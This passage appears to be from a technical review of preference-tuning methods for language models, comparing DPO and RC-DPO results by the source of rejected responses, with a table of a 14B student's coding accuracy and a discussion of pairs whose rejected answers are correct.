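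Measurements on the 14-billion-parameter student partly agree. The average gradient per token was 1.8 to 1.9 times as large for errors from the three smallest models as for the fine-tuned student's own. But training on the 7B model's errors gave better accuracy than training on those of the student's original version, even though their gradients were almost the same size, so gradient size can't be the whole explanation. Neither group varied the source of the chosen responses, so we don't know whether that source affects the choice between easy and hard errors.

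### Whether a protective loss changes the ranking

Near misses should be safer with a loss that keeps the chosen response likely. Cai and colleagues ran a related test with RC-DPO, a variant that rescales the chosen and rejected gradients to the same size. The table shows the 14B student's accuracy on programming problems when it always took the most probable next token.

| Source of the rejected responses | DPO | RC-DPO |
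|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned student | 63.3 | 62.2 |
| Original version of the student | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| 3B model | 64.3 | 64.3 |

The smaller model's errors worked better as rejected responses than the fine-tuned student's under both losses. In some pairs, the chosen response didn't lose probability and the rejected one didn't gain any. With RC-DPO, the share of such pairs rose from 12.5% to 18.6% for the 3B model's errors but fell from 5.3% to 1.0% for the fine-tuned student's. Imbalance between the two gradients is therefore unlikely to explain why smaller models' errors work better.

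The test doesn't answer the question for responses with nearly identical wording, where displacement is the greater danger. RC-DPO also has no likelihood term to directly reward a higher probability for the chosen response. RISE includes one, but removing it lowered scores only slightly. To find out whether protection against displacement makes near misses more useful, researchers would have to train on the same easy and hard pairs with both plain DPO and a protective loss.

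### Rejected responses with correct answers

The evidence conflicts most sharply on rejected responses that reach the right answer. When Di and colleagues removed the requirement for a wrong answer from their generator's reward, the student trained on the generator's solutions lost 6.3 points in maths. In *Decomposing the Delta*, pairs whose rejected answer was correct slightly improved the student's maths, whether the chosen answer was right or wrong.

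The source of the responses may explain much of this. In the second study, one model wrote both responses in every pair. If both answers are right and the order within each pair is random, the chosen and rejected gradients have the same average, so the average first update is zero. Such pairs are unlikely to help or harm much. In the first study, the student wrote the chosen responses and the generator wrote the rejected ones. Without the wrong-answer condition, the generator's reward favoured any well-argued, high-scoring solution, so its solutions may have been better than the student's. DPO would then have repeatedly pushed the student away from better solutions, and the high learning rate could have made the damage worse.

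This account is uncertain because Di and colleagues infer that the generator wrote correct solutions and don't report how many. It also doesn't explain why the student in *Decomposing the Delta* improved even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right, although that gain was small enough that it could be due to chance.
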